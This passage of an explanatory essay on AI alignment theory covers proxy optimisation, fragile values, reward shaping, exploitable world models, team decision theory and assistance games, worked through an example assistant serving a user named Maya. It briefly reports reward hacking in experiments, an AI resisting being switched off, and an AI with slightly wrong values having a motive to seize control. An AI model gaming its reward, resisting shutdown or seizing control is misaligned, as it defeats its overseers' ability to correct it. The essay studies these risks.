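| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first, because revenue and engagement were low. After the midpoint the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls.

Their first theorem explains the last row. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound. Otherwise the agent could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.

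The final state need not be bad, but a second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. The condition holds if and only if optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes true utility down to any chosen level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are the typical reason the condition holds. As the agent moves more resources into one attribute, each further unit adds less utility, until the gain is smaller than the utility lost from other attributes.

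In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, the proxy counts only x, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If beauty can't fall below 0, an agent that maximizes the proxy reaches a happiness of about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would give up 10 points of beauty to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and true utility would be about −5.7.

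Neth uses the version with a floor of 0 to criticise the second theorem. A principal who starts with 3 of each attribute drops from a utility of 6 to 4.25, but one who starts with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a proxy will make anyone worse off when the omitted attribute has a fairly high floor. The theorem also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail for people with such functions too.

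He proposes a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and if every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Combined with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy will eventually leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. For example, an academic department that rewards its staff for the number of papers they publish might gain from accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all significance. The condition requires only a ranking of states, so it doesn't depend on how strong the principal's preferences are. It also doesn't determine how soon the loss arrives.

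Neth notes another limit of the model, that it mainly covers proxies that omit some attributes. A proxy can instead count every attribute but use a simpler formula, such as weighting them all equally. It can also count something the principal doesn't care about, because that thing usually occurs alongside something she does care about. The first theorem can be extended to this last kind of proxy, but not to one that counts every attribute.

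### Proxies that are almost right

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider proxies much closer to the true objective. They suppose researchers can guarantee that an agent's value function passes some test of similarity to the human one, and that the agent then optimises the world with ever greater power. They call the agent's value function catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level in the limit, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation.

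In the simplest case, the world has finitely many states, and the test limits the share of states on which the two utility functions differ. Both functions use a scale from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. In one example, two trains are approaching a junction, and the agent controls a switch for each. An unnecessary turn delays a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
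|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three out of four states, but with enough power it will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic utility function can pass any test that tolerates even one wrong state. Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and researchers would have to rule out an error in every one.

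A test can exclude catastrophic functions more easily when people rate some state as perfect. Suppose people gave a utility of 1 to the state in which both trains go straight. An agent that agreed, but also gave the crash a 1, would be equally willing to choose either state. A catastrophic function would have to get both states wrong, so a test that allowed only one error in four would exclude it.

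The second case is a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Here the test limits how often the two functions differ by more than some tolerance at randomly sampled states. No such test is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic function, however small the tolerance and the permitted frequency. One can build such a function by taking the human one and adding a thin spike that rises to 1 at a state where the human function is lowest. Some further changes make the spike the only highest point of the agent's function. The spike can be as thin as necessary to pass the test, and a sufficiently powerful agent will still head for it. If the spike took up a millionth of the sampled space, a check of 10,000 random states would miss it 99% of the time.

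In the third case, which Neth thought the earlier model had neglected, the agent's proxy includes every attribute that people value but may trade them off differently. The agent will then end up in a state where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy of this kind leads the agent to each such state, so the worst of these states sets the limit on the harm. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

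The same theorem is rather reassuring in Maya's case. The assistant that failed her exam cared about the wedding and the cold, as she does, but it minded the cold too much and chose the late train (worth 90 to her) over the early one (worth 95). Staying at home is worth 0 to her, but no assistant with this kind of proxy would keep her there, because the late train improves her chance of attending and exposes her to no extra cold. If these are the only options, she loses at most 5 points from a wrong trade-off. The harm depends on what the agent can do as well as on how far its objective is from hers.

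### What kind of closeness is enough?

These theorems show that harmful near matches exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked function isn't very natural, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible function. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, but simplicity again depends on the language used to describe them, and by choosing that language one can make a given function almost as likely or unlikely as one wants.

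Skalse and colleagues make a similar concession about hackability. A policy that ranks low under the proxy and high under the true reward may do no harm, because the agent is unlikely to come across it, just as a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by chance. But they also cite an experimental study by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards for nine settings. Optimising those proxies led to reward hacking in five of them. The result shows that hacking is a practical problem, but it doesn't measure how often hacking would arise by accident, because the researchers chose the proxies themselves.

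The theorems also rely on particular meanings of "near". The railway and spike examples limit how often the agent is wrong but not how wrong it can be. A limit on the size of the error gives a very different result. Suppose that the agent's utility for every outcome is within ε of the principal's, once both are on the same scale. If the agent chooses x and the principal would have chosen y, then

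U_P(x) ≥ U_A(x) − ε ≥ U_A(y) − ε ≥ U_P(y) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the agent prefers x to y or is indifferent. The principal loses at most 2ε, however powerful the agent is.

The assistant with a favourite file format, for example, added 1 to Maya's utilities whenever it could use that format. Subtracting 0.5 from all its utilities changes none of its preferences and puts every number within 0.5 of hers, so its choices can never leave her more than 1 point worse off, on her 10-point scale, than her best option would. The strict definition counts this assistant as misaligned, even though the most harm its choices can do is small.

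Small errors add up over a long sequence of choices. If each reward is within ε of the true one, the discounted returns can differ by as much as ε/(1 − γ), and the principal can lose twice that amount. With γ = 0.9 the limit is 20ε, and with γ = 0.99 it is 200ε. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a related limit for an agent with the right rewards and slightly wrong beliefs about how the world works.)

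A near match is safe if it is near everywhere, including in states that nobody has tried. Sampling can show that large errors are rare, but it can't rule out one in an unsampled state, and one is enough to break the guarantee. A developer also needs a reason to think that the agent's values don't change abruptly between the tested states or outside them. That reason would have to come from knowing how the agent learns or from inspecting the agent itself.

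### Limiting the optimisation

Another way to limit the harm is to optimise less. The catastrophes that Cross and colleagues describe occur in the limit as the agent's power grows to infinity. One of their models makes the probability of each state proportional to its initial probability times exp(k × the value the agent gives it), where k measures the agent's power. If all four railway states start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% when k is 0, 31% when it is 1, 70% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50.

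The power an agent needs to reach a mistake grows slowly as the mistake gets rarer. If the agent rates each of 1,000 good states at 0.9 and one disaster at 1, the disaster becomes as likely as all the good states together when k, the agent's power, is about 69. With a million good states, the mistake is a thousand times rarer, but k only has to double to about 138.

Cross and colleagues therefore recommend designs such as quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. Suppose it has 10,000 plans, and its proxy wrongly ranks 10 disastrous ones at the top. An agent that maximised the proxy would always choose a disaster. A quantilizer that picked from the top 10%, which is 1,000 plans, would have a 1% chance of choosing one. The top 0.1% contains only the 10 disasters, so picking from it would be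 no safer than maximising. Picking from the top 10% is safer, but most of those plans are worse than the best harmless one. A 1% risk is also too high for an agent that makes many such decisions, since the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent choices is 63%.

The principal could also step in while the agent works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under further assumptions, including that the agent wastes no resources, she can keep gaining if she regularly updates the proxy to include the attributes that matter most to her at the time. This also requires that the agent not change the world faster than she can respond. If the agent also holds every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy always contains the attributes that matter most and least to her at the margin, the process converges to the best state that the available resources allow. Neth objects that she would need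 to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and if she could do that, she would hardly need a proxy.

He discusses a less demanding strategy of optimising the best available proxy and stopping when things start getting worse. He notes that Karwowski and colleagues suggest early stopping for reinforcement learning. The principal only has to know whether her utility is rising or falling. That can still be hard, because the effects may appear late or have other causes. An AI may also resist being switched off. For the content feed, the best moment to stop was when the true total reached 20. Revenue and engagement were still rising then, and the designers found it hardest to measure well-being, whose fall would have been a warning.

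### Is value fragile?

The worry behind these models is older than the theorems. In 2009 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that powerful optimisation for a slightly altered version of it would produce a world of almost no worth. In one of his examples, an AI that lacked only the human dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one good experience.

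The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates several claims that people tend to run together. One is that slightly different values lead to very different worlds under extreme optimisation. Another is that people or AIs who start out slightly different would end up with different values after reflection. Either of these could be true without the other. A third is that future agents will optimise in an extreme way. Carlsmith thinks that how intensely an agent pursues something may be partly separate from its intelligence, whereas many people assume that any very intelligent agent with goals will optimise this way.

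He also warns against relying on the standard example of an AI that wants only paperclips. Its values are so far from ours that even mild optimisation for paperclips would leave little that people care about. It is less clear what would happen if an AI tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had a somewhat distorted idea of what those words mean. It might behave almost exactly as intended in ordinary situations. The distortion would matter most in extreme situations, where the AI's idea of those words differs from the intended one.

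Some values are not fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be satisfied if another agent makes as many as possible. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering can accept many different futures, as long as they contain little of it. Carlsmith suggests that a modest concern for what others value can also remove the fragility, especially in agents whose other wants are easy to satisfy. An AI that needed only a small share of the world's resources for its own purposes could let people use the rest as they wished while giving up little itself.

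If values are fragile, however, a future run by people could look almost worthless to an AI with slightly different values, just as the AI's ideal future could look almost worthless to people. Carlsmith points out that this would give the AI a stronger motive to seize control, even if the attempt was risky. Credible commitments to share power could weaken that motive, because the AI would then have something to lose by trying.

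## What can a limited agent get wrong with exactly the right objective?

Suppose the developer gives the assistant exactly Maya's rewards. The assistant still has to work out which actions lead to them. It may not look far enough ahead, and it may be wrong about how the world works. Both failures can happen even when the assistant acts alone and has no need to coordinate with Maya.

### One leg at a time

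On the way to the wedding, the inland route gave rewards of 0 and then 10, and the coastal route gave 1 and then 0. An assistant that considers only the next leg compares 0 with 1, takes the coastal route and makes Maya late. Shaping moved the inland reward of 10 forward to the junction. With the shaped rewards, the same assistant compares 10 with 1 and goes inland. The two reward functions rank every policy the same way, so the strict definition counts the assistant as aligned in both cases, but Maya gets to the wedding on time only when the assistant uses the shaped rewards.

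The proof that shaping is harmless compares complete returns, but an assistant that looks only one leg ahead never calculates a complete return. Jenner and colleagues explain that the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which shaping adds to the return, vanishes over an endless discounted path. For a planner that stops after n steps, the term remains and acts as a guess at the value of what comes next. The junction's potential of 10 was a perfect guess, because the rest of the inland route is worth 10.

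A bad guess also leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. If the coastal junction also gets a potential, of 20, the coastal rewards become 21 and −20. They still add up to 1, but the short-sighted assistant goes back to choosing the coast.

### Learning from different starting points

Many agents learn from experience instead of planning with known rewards. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return it will get if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. After each step, the agent adds the reward it just received to the highest Q-value for the next state, and moves the old estimate partway towards that sum.

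Suppose the assistant starts with every estimate at 0, moves an estimate halfway to its new value at each update, doesn't discount future rewards and tries each route once. With the original rewards, the first inland leg brings 0 and leads to a junction whose estimate is still 0, so the inland estimate stays at 0. The first coastal leg brings 1, so the coastal estimate rises to 0.5. If the assistant now always takes the route with the higher estimate, it will take the coast forever. A second inland trip would correct this. The second leg of the first trip raised the junction's estimate to 5, so the inland estimate would rise to 2.5, while the coastal one can never exceed 1. With the shaped rewards, one inland trip is enough, because the reward at the junction raises the inland estimate to 5 on that trip.

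*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that shaping has the same effect as changing a learner's starting estimates. It compared a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with each state's potential added to its estimates there. Given the same experiences, both learners' estimates change by the same amounts. In the example, the second learner starts with an estimate of 10 at the inland junction. Its first inland leg brings 0 and leads to a state that it rates at 10, so its inland estimate moves halfway to 10, which is again 5. The potential raises the estimates for all actions in a state equally, and almost all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between those estimates. Under those rules, after the same experiences, both learners have the same chance of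 taking any given action next.

A potential therefore works like an initial estimate of how good each state is, which experience eventually overrides if the agent keeps trying every action. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for the equivalence as unrealistically strict. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the equivalence fails when the potential changes during learning.

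Learning that eventually succeeds can also take a long time. Wiewiora points out that if a learner's starting estimates are too low, the time it needs to find its goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a grid of 625 squares, with a reward only for reaching the far corner. They set each square's potential to its true value under the best policy, which should be the best guidance a potential can give. An agent whose estimates all started at 0.01 learned the route quickly, but agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not settled on it after 100,000 steps.

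With these potentials, the best actions have a shaped reward of 0 and all others have a negative one. An agent that starts at 1 rates every untried action above the ones it has tried, so it has to try them all. An agent that starts at −1 may try a poor action early, find it better than expected and keep repeating it. These agents all have the same objective, but an agent that has to act before it has finished learning may never reach the behaviour that its objective favours.

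### The right rewards with a wrong map

More foresight and practice don't help an agent that plans with false beliefs about the world. For example, the assistant that shared Maya's utilities but thought the late train was 97% reliable booked a train worth 90 to her instead of one worth 95.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a general definition of this failure. Write J_T(π) for a policy's expected return under the true transition probabilities, and J_M(π) for its expected return under the agent's model of them. The model is exploitable if there are policies π and π′ with

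J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_M(π) < J_M(π′)

The rewards are the same on both sides. In the definition of hackable rewards, the world stayed the same and the rewards differed.

A smaller error can leave the assistant's best choice unchanged but still make it misrank other options. If the assistant believes that the late train is 92% reliable, it values that train at 92 and correctly books the early one. Suppose it could also follow a policy of taking the early train with a probability of 96% and otherwise keeping Maya at home, which is worth 0 to her. This policy is worth 91.2 whatever the late train's reliability. It is actually better than the late train, but the assistant ranks it lower.

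The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a wrong model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or one of the two sets of transition probabilities makes all policies equally good.

The proof for hackable rewards doesn't carry over, because it relied on expected return being a weighted sum of the rewards. Expected return is not a weighted sum of the transition probabilities, since an error about one step also changes which states the agent expects to reach later. The new proof considers small changes to a policy. If the true return and the return under the model increase fastest in different directions at some policy, a small change can raise one and lower the other, so the model ranks the policies before and after the change the wrong way round. If the directions agree throughout some region,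 they agree across the whole space of policies, because return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. The two rankings are then identical.

The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that hardly randomise. It can fail if the agent chooses from a short list of policies. One of the paper's examples has two equally likely starting states, and in each state one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The agent has three policies to choose from, which take the rewarded action in both states, in one particular state, or in neither. It ranks them correctly however wrong its model is about where the actions lead. The paper leaves open what would guarantee safety for finite lists in general.

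### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

An exploitable model may do little harm. In the example with the 92% estimate, the policy that sometimes keeps Maya at home is only 1.2 points better than the late train, and the assistant still books the early train. The paper therefore defines a weaker standard. A model is ε-exploitable if some policy is truly better than another by more than ε but worse by more than ε under the model.

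Suppose that every reward is between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probability for any set of next states, over all states and actions. The expression 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon, and is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. A model can't be ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With an error of 1% and a tolerance of 1, H is 11 steps. Extending H to 101 steps with the same tolerance would require an error of 0.01%, a hundred times smaller.

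No better general guarantee is possible, because a simple case reaches this limit. Suppose the assistant pays for Maya's rail subscription every day with one of two cards, and each day the subscription is active is worth 1. One card always works, but each day the other is used, it has a 1% chance of cancelling the subscription for good. The assistant has mixed up the cards and always uses the risky one.

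| Effective horizon | Return with the safe card | Return with the risky card | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 101 days | 101 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

With the same small error, Maya loses a tenth of what she gets over the short horizon, and as much as she gets over the long one. Within the safe horizon, the true return of any policy is within ε of its return under the model. An agent that picks the best policy according to its model therefore loses at most 2ε, for the same reason as an agent whose utilities are all within ε of the principal's. But a developer needs to know how wrong the model can be to use the formula. The theorem also covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions.

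One response to an unreliable model is to plan less far ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that an agent with little data should use a shorter effective horizon. But shortening the horizon means lowering the discount factor, which can change how the same reward function ranks policies. So a developer who follows this advice to serve Maya better may give the assistant an objective that differs from hers.

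### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ask in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's, a question they say researchers seldom raise. They build on *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which formulated what is now known as the optimal reward problem.

The designer begins with an agent that learns and plans in a fixed way, and a function F that scores the agent's whole history by her own standard. She can give the agent any reward function r from some set R. For each one, she considers how the agent would behave in the environments it is likely to meet, and takes the average score. The optimal reward is

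r* = the r in R with the highest E[F(history of the agent using r)]

The set includes the designer's own reward, so r* can't do worse than that reward, on average, by her standard. It can do better only if the agent pursues her reward imperfectly.

The gap can be very large. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, uses a simulated bird as its agent, in a grid of nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps.

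The researchers considered rewards with two parts. The first was the designer's own reward, which was 1 when the bird had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. This is 0 for an action the bird has just taken there and close to 1 for one it hasn't taken there for a long time. They searched for the best pair of weights for the two parts, averaging the results over 200 random sequences of worm locations.

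| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. It could plan ahead without limit, but its model of the world depended only on its current observation. It could not represent that it had just emptied a corridor, so it expected food where it had found food before, and got stuck. With the reward for novelty, it kept going round the corridors and ate what it came across.

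Sorg and colleagues ran the same task for 200,000 steps and added a bird that kept track of which corridors it had searched. That bird ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the limited bird with its best reward. Changing the reward therefore made up for much of the missing memory, but not all of it.

Shaping could not have had this effect. As Singh and colleagues explain, it leaves the best policies unchanged and its influence fades as the agent learns, but this bird has to keep exploring all its life. The reward that served the designer best gives novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating, so it isn't her objective in another form. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) makes a similar comparison for agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead. Such agents often use a rule that scores the state where planning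 stops, much as a shaping potential does. For many of these agents, a reward function can reproduce the effect of any such rule, but some reward functions have effects that no such rule can reproduce.

A designer may have trouble finding the right reward, however. In one of the 2009 experiments, the score counted only eating, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The best of 3,240 reward functions penalised thirst, and the results depended heavily on the size of the penalty. If the penalty was too large, the agent spent its time drinking and didn't eat enough. The researchers compared the reward functions by simulating whole lifetimes under each one. A developer can't try thousands of assistants on Maya's life and keep the best one. The method also takes F as given, so it doesn't help anyone find out what she wants.

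A reward chosen in this way is also a misleading record of what the designer wants. An agent that took the bird's reward literally would conclude that its designer cared mostly about novelty. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which cites this research, considers designers who are themselves limited. It proposes that an agent treat the reward it receives as evidence about the designer's true objective, on the assumption that the reward leads to roughly the right behaviour.

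### Misaligned or incompetent?

A defender of the strict definition can reply that these are all failures of competence. The definition concerns what an agent prefers, and the short-sighted assistant prefers what Maya prefers but doesn't find the policy she would rank highest. Sourbut and colleagues, for example, measure an agent's alignment separately from its capabilities.

The optimal reward problem lends some support to this reply. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differed from the designer's. This seems almost true by definition, because if an agent always finds the best policy under the designer's own reward, no other reward can lead it to a policy she likes better. They also tested the idea with a bird that could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, and searched for the best reward at each planning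 depth. The bird needed at most eight steps to reach the worm and eat it. When it could plan at least that far, the designer's own reward was the best. When it couldn't plan at all, it moved at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, a different reward helped, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead would have.

The distinction also matters in practice because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the assistant has Maya's rewards and goes by the coast because it looks only one leg ahead, a longer look-ahead will fix the problem. But a longer look-ahead will make the assistant better at delaying her if it goes by the coast because its objective rewards making her late.

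But even on this reply, an exact match isn't enough for good behaviour, so a principal also needs to know what the agent can do. The strict definition counts the bird that ate one worm as aligned with its designer, but not the bird that ate more than 400. All real agents have limits, so a designer who insists on an exact match may get a worse agent by her own standard. A reward that compensates for a limit also has to change when the limit does. If the designer gave the second bird a better memory but kept its reward, the bird would pursue novelty more effectively, which might or might not bring it more worms.

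It can also be unclear which kind of failure has occurred. An assistant that looks only one leg ahead behaves exactly like one that can plan without limit but has a discount factor of 0. If Maya's own discount factor is 0.9, the strict definition can count the first assistant as aligned and the second as misaligned, though they make the same bookings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would also reverse it in an agent that understood the world perfectly. But a wrong reward function can sometimes reverse a ranking that no wrong model could. For example, suppose that each action earns a fixed reward wherever the agent takes it, and that the agent compares only policies that choose actions in the same way in every state. Mistakes about where actions lead can't change the ranking of these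 policies, so an agent that ranks them wrongly must have the wrong rewards. In most other cases, an observer who sees the assistant book the late train can't tell from that booking alone whether it has misjudged the train or doesn't share Maya's preferences.

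## Why can a principal and an agent with one shared payoff still fail?

Suppose the assistant has Maya's exact utilities and no trouble planning or learning. It can still let her down, because the outcome often depends on what she does too.

Say Maya has lost her phone and her ticket on the way to the wedding. The assistant can send a new ticket to station A or station B, and she has to guess which. A fast train leaves from A and a slow one from B. If she goes to one station and the ticket is at the other, she misses the ceremony.

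| | Ticket at A | Ticket at B |
|---|---|---|
| Maya goes to A | 10 | 0 |
| Maya goes to B | 0 | 4 |

This is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff from every outcome. If Maya expects the ticket at B, she should go to B, because 4 is better than 0. Likewise, if the assistant expects her at B, it should send the ticket there. Both then choose B, and both expectations are correct. Neither could gain by changing stations alone, although both would prefer that they had both chosen A.

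Maya should go to A only if she thinks the chance of finding the ticket there is above 2/7, or about 29%. If she thinks it is 25%, A is worth 2.5 to her and B is worth 3. Her utility function doesn't determine what she expects the assistant to do, so giving the assistant the same function doesn't settle which station they choose.

### Teams whose members know different things

In a 1972 book, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out a theory of teams, which they defined as groups whose members want the same thing but decide separately, on different information. Pratt and Zeckhauser observe that team members need no incentive to cooperate, so only the limits and costs of passing on information hold them back. But this assumes that a central authority works out everyone's strategy in advance, and Maya and her assistant have no such authority.

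An information structure specifies what each member observes in each state of the world, or how likely each observation is. A team decision rule gives each member an action for everything that member might observe. Write s for the state, o_P and o_A for what the principal and the agent observe, and d_P and d_A for their parts of the rule. The value of the joint rule is

V(d_P, d_A) = E[u(s, d_P(o_P), d_A(o_A))]

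with a single utility function u, because the payoff is shared.

Suppose the fast train fails to run on 20% of days, and going to station A is then worth nothing. The assistant can see the departure board, but Maya can't. Their best joint rule is to always choose A, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. On the bad days the assistant knows Maya is heading for the wrong station, but it gains nothing by sending the ticket to B without her. If it could warn her, both would switch to B on those days and the average would rise to 8.8.

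If both always choose B, the value is only 4, yet neither can raise it by changing only their own choices. Team theorists call such a rule person-by-person optimal. The pair can lose 0.8 because Maya can't see the board, and another 4 because they have settled on the wrong rule.

### When individual improvements are enough

In 1962 Radner proved that some teams can't get stuck like this. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates his theorem for costs that are convex and differentiable, which is the same as requiring payoffs to be concave and differentiable. A payoff is concave if an average of two plans is never worth less than the average of their values. Under these and some technical conditions, a joint rule is the best one if no member can improve it alone.

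For example, Maya makes x kilos of pasta for a party and the assistant orders y kilos of sauce, up to 10 of each. Their shared payoff is x + y − (x − y)². At 4 kilos each, the payoff is 8. If Maya alone adds half a kilo, the payoff rises to 8.25, and the assistant then has a reason to add some sauce. By taking turns they reach 10 kilos each, the best plan.

Smoothness matters as well as concavity. If the payoff is x + y − 2|x − y|, which is also concave, 4 kilos each is still worth 8. Adding a kilo of only pasta or only sauce reduces the payoff to 7. Adding a kilo of each would raise it to 10, but neither Maya nor the assistant has a reason to go first.

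The station game isn't concave, even if the players can randomise. If both toss a coin, their expected payoff is 3.5, while the average of the payoffs for meeting at A and meeting at B is 7. Yüksel and Saldi note that convexity, a natural property of problems with one fully informed decision-maker, fails in a large class of team problems. Signals are one reason it fails. A lamp in the window could mean A and no lamp B, or the other way round. Either code works perfectly, but Maya learns nothing from a half-and-half mixture of the two.

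Without concavity, finding the best joint rule may require a huge search. If each of two members sees one of ten possible observations and chooses between two actions, each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules, so there are more than a million pairs. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. It also notes an easier case, found by Radner: if all the random quantities are Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, some optimal rule makes each member's action a linear function of what that member observes.

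Planning is harder still for teams that act repeatedly, because a rule has to cover every history of observations. Ten yes-or-no observations can produce 1,024 histories, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign one of two actions to each, a number with more than 300 digits. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in 2000 that planning for such teams is NEXP-complete. General algorithms for this problem take doubly exponential time.

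### A reward that only the human knows

In the station game, the assistant knew what Maya wanted. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a game in which the robot has to find out what the human wants, which researchers now call an assistance game. The human and the robot receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human observes θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities by watching her. If she wants coffee, the robot should fetch her some, not want coffee itself. If an outcome includes the value of θ, their utility functions match exactly, because both give every outcome the same number.

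In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| Person makes | Robot makes | Value of person's items | Value of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
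| Two staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1 | 50 | 51 |

If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that θ was below 0.5, probably well below, and make only staples. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later, because the robot learns that she values the two kinds about equally. For any θ, making two staples leads to a total of 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. So she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

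A person who does what is best for her on each task can be a poor teacher for a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with 500 simulated reward functions on a navigation task. Robots that watched instructive demonstrations later served the simulated person better than robots that watched expert ones.

Teaching makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour, since the observer also has to know whether the person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the two ways a robot can get this wrong. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching. In any common-payoff game, a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. This is because a literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so a pedagogic robot can't do better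 with her. A teaching human chooses her best response to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal human would.

Assistance games are easier to solve than most repeated team problems because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. Earlier experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) works in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

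However, solving the game on paper doesn't coordinate the players. The human and robot could achieve the best pair of policies if they agreed on everything before she learned θ, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to program both players this way. The human's part can also be demanding. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that her best action generally depends on the robot's current beliefs, so she has to keep track of those too.

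Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let a human principal and an AI agent learn to work together over many rounds. They compare the pair's total payoff with that of the best joint policy in hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that payoff, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Halving the shortfall per round therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two share a string of random numbers, the shortfall grows only as T^(1/2), and halving it per round takes about four times as many rounds. Both guarantees require the human to follow an algorithm as well.

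### The off-switch game

An assistance game can also show when an agent should let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action worth U to a human. Only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

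Suppose Maya's assistant wants to book her a non-refundable holiday. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the holiday is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Booking at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the assistant waits, Maya will allow the good booking and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. In general, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

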